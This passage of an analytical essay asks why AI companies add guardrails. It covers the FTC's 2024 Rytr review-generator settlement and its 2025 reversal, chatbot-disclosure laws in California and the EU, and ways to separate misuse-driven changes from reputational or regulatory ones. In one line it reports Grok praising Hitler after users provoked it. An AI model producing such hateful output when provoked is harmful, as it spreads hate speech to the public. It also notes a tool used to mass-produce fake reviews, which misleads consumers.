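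The order lasted about a year. The FTC says it reopened the case and set the order aside on December 22, 2025. The vote was 2–0, and one of the two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the settlement in 2024. The FTC said the original complaint had failed to meet the legal requirements and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had told the agency to review its old orders for such burdens.

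The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* sets out the legal argument. A company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive in at least three situations:

- It supplies deceptive marketing material itself.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

The commissioners found that none of these applied. An honest customer could use Rytr to draft a review and then correct it, and the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any published false review. Ferguson had argued in 2024 that the case against Rytr would apply equally to the makers of pencils, printers and billboards.

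The objection about missing evidence is fair. Nobody had traced the generated text to a review site, which investigators could at least have tried to do. The comparison with pencils is weaker, because a pencil manufacturer has no record of what its customers write. Rytr's records showed that one customer had generated 83,000 reviews of moving companies, far more than anyone could write from experience. That gave Rytr good reason to ask questions, even if it didn't prove fraud.

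A limit on the number of reviews each subscriber could generate would have been a better guardrail than a ban. Only 630 subscribers had generated more than 100 reviews each, and hardly any of them could have been describing their own purchases. A cap at 100 would have affected few people and still let others get help with a single honest review. Neither the settlement nor its reversal required such a cap.

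Rytr's case passes the tests of timing, stated reason and fit if the settlement is treated as the guardrail and the mass production of reviews as the incident. But the makeup of the commission and the government's policy on AI changed between 2024 and 2025, while the records of those reviews stayed the same.

### Laws against bots that pose as people

Lawmakers have also required chatbots to disclose that they are bots, and some of these rules are older than ChatGPT. Since July 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to get them to buy something or to influence their vote. An operator can comply by disclosing that the account is a bot. The legislators were reacting mainly to automated social media accounts, including those that spread political messages around the 2016 election.

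The dating-app studio appears to have broken this law whenever a user was in California. The law evidently did not deter the studio, which operated from China.

In October 2025, California enacted a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to give clear notice that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it was human. Much of the pressure for the law came from the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Those deaths are a different problem from fraud, but the notice would also have helped the studio's victims.

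The European Union's AI Act similarly requires companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date this duty begins to apply. The European Commission proposed the rule in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT's release, so misuse of consumer chatbots cannot have prompted it, although it may have strengthened the case for the rule later.

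These laws require companies to disclose that their chatbots are AI, whether or not they have caught anyone misusing them. A firm that has never had a romance scammer among its customers has the same duty as one that has banned hundreds, so even if every chatbot in Europe identifies itself, that will be little evidence of how much fraud the companies have found.

### How to tell the explanations apart

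Companies may add guardrails in response to misuse, but also to protect their reputations, reassure advertisers, satisfy regulators or prevent harms they foresee. Often a company has several of these motives at once. For example, after Grok praised Hitler, xAI promised to block hate speech. It could have been responding to the users who provoked Grok, to the newspaper reports or to advertisers on X who would not want their products next to such posts.

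Journalists often imitate abusers, so it can be hard to tell whether a company added a guardrail in response to misuse or to protect its reputation. Google's retraining of Gemini after the Reuters investigation passes all three tests, but no fraudster was involved. Researchers could measure the effect of publicity by reporting similar faults to a company, some privately and some through a newspaper, and comparing how quickly the company fixed them. If it fixed the published ones much sooner, concern for its reputation would probably explain the difference.

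If regulators influenced a guardrail, it should differ by region or coincide with a new law. A chatbot that identifies itself as a chatbot in Europe but not elsewhere, or starts to do so in the week a law takes effect, is probably following the law. Advertisers should have the most influence on products that carry ads. If a company tightened its rules on hateful content shortly before it began selling ads in its chatbot, and left the same model's API unchanged, that would suggest advertisers influenced the change. None of the cases above provides such a comparison, so the influence of advertisers remains mostly a guess.

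The best evidence that a company built a guardrail out of foresight is a document from before the first incident that names the harm and the planned measure. OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement comes close. But companies can publicly predict a harm and do little about it, so the measure itself must also exist before the first incident.

Companies could settle many of these questions by keeping a dated log of their guardrails and letting an outside auditor read it. The log would record when staff first saw a type of abuse, when they changed the product, their reason at the time, and how often the abuse occurred before and after. It wouldn't need to reveal how a detector works. A reason an engineer wrote down before making a change is more reliable than one the company publishes in a blog post afterwards.

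The strongest evidence that misuse prompted a guardrail would be a company adding one after abuse that nobody outside had noticed, because neither bad publicity nor a regulator's complaint could explain the change. Anthropic's response to the fake news operation in Bangladesh may be an example, since Anthropic says it found the operator through its own investigations. The Central African and Kenyan cases are less clear, because outsiders had alerted Anthropic and would have known if it had done nothing.
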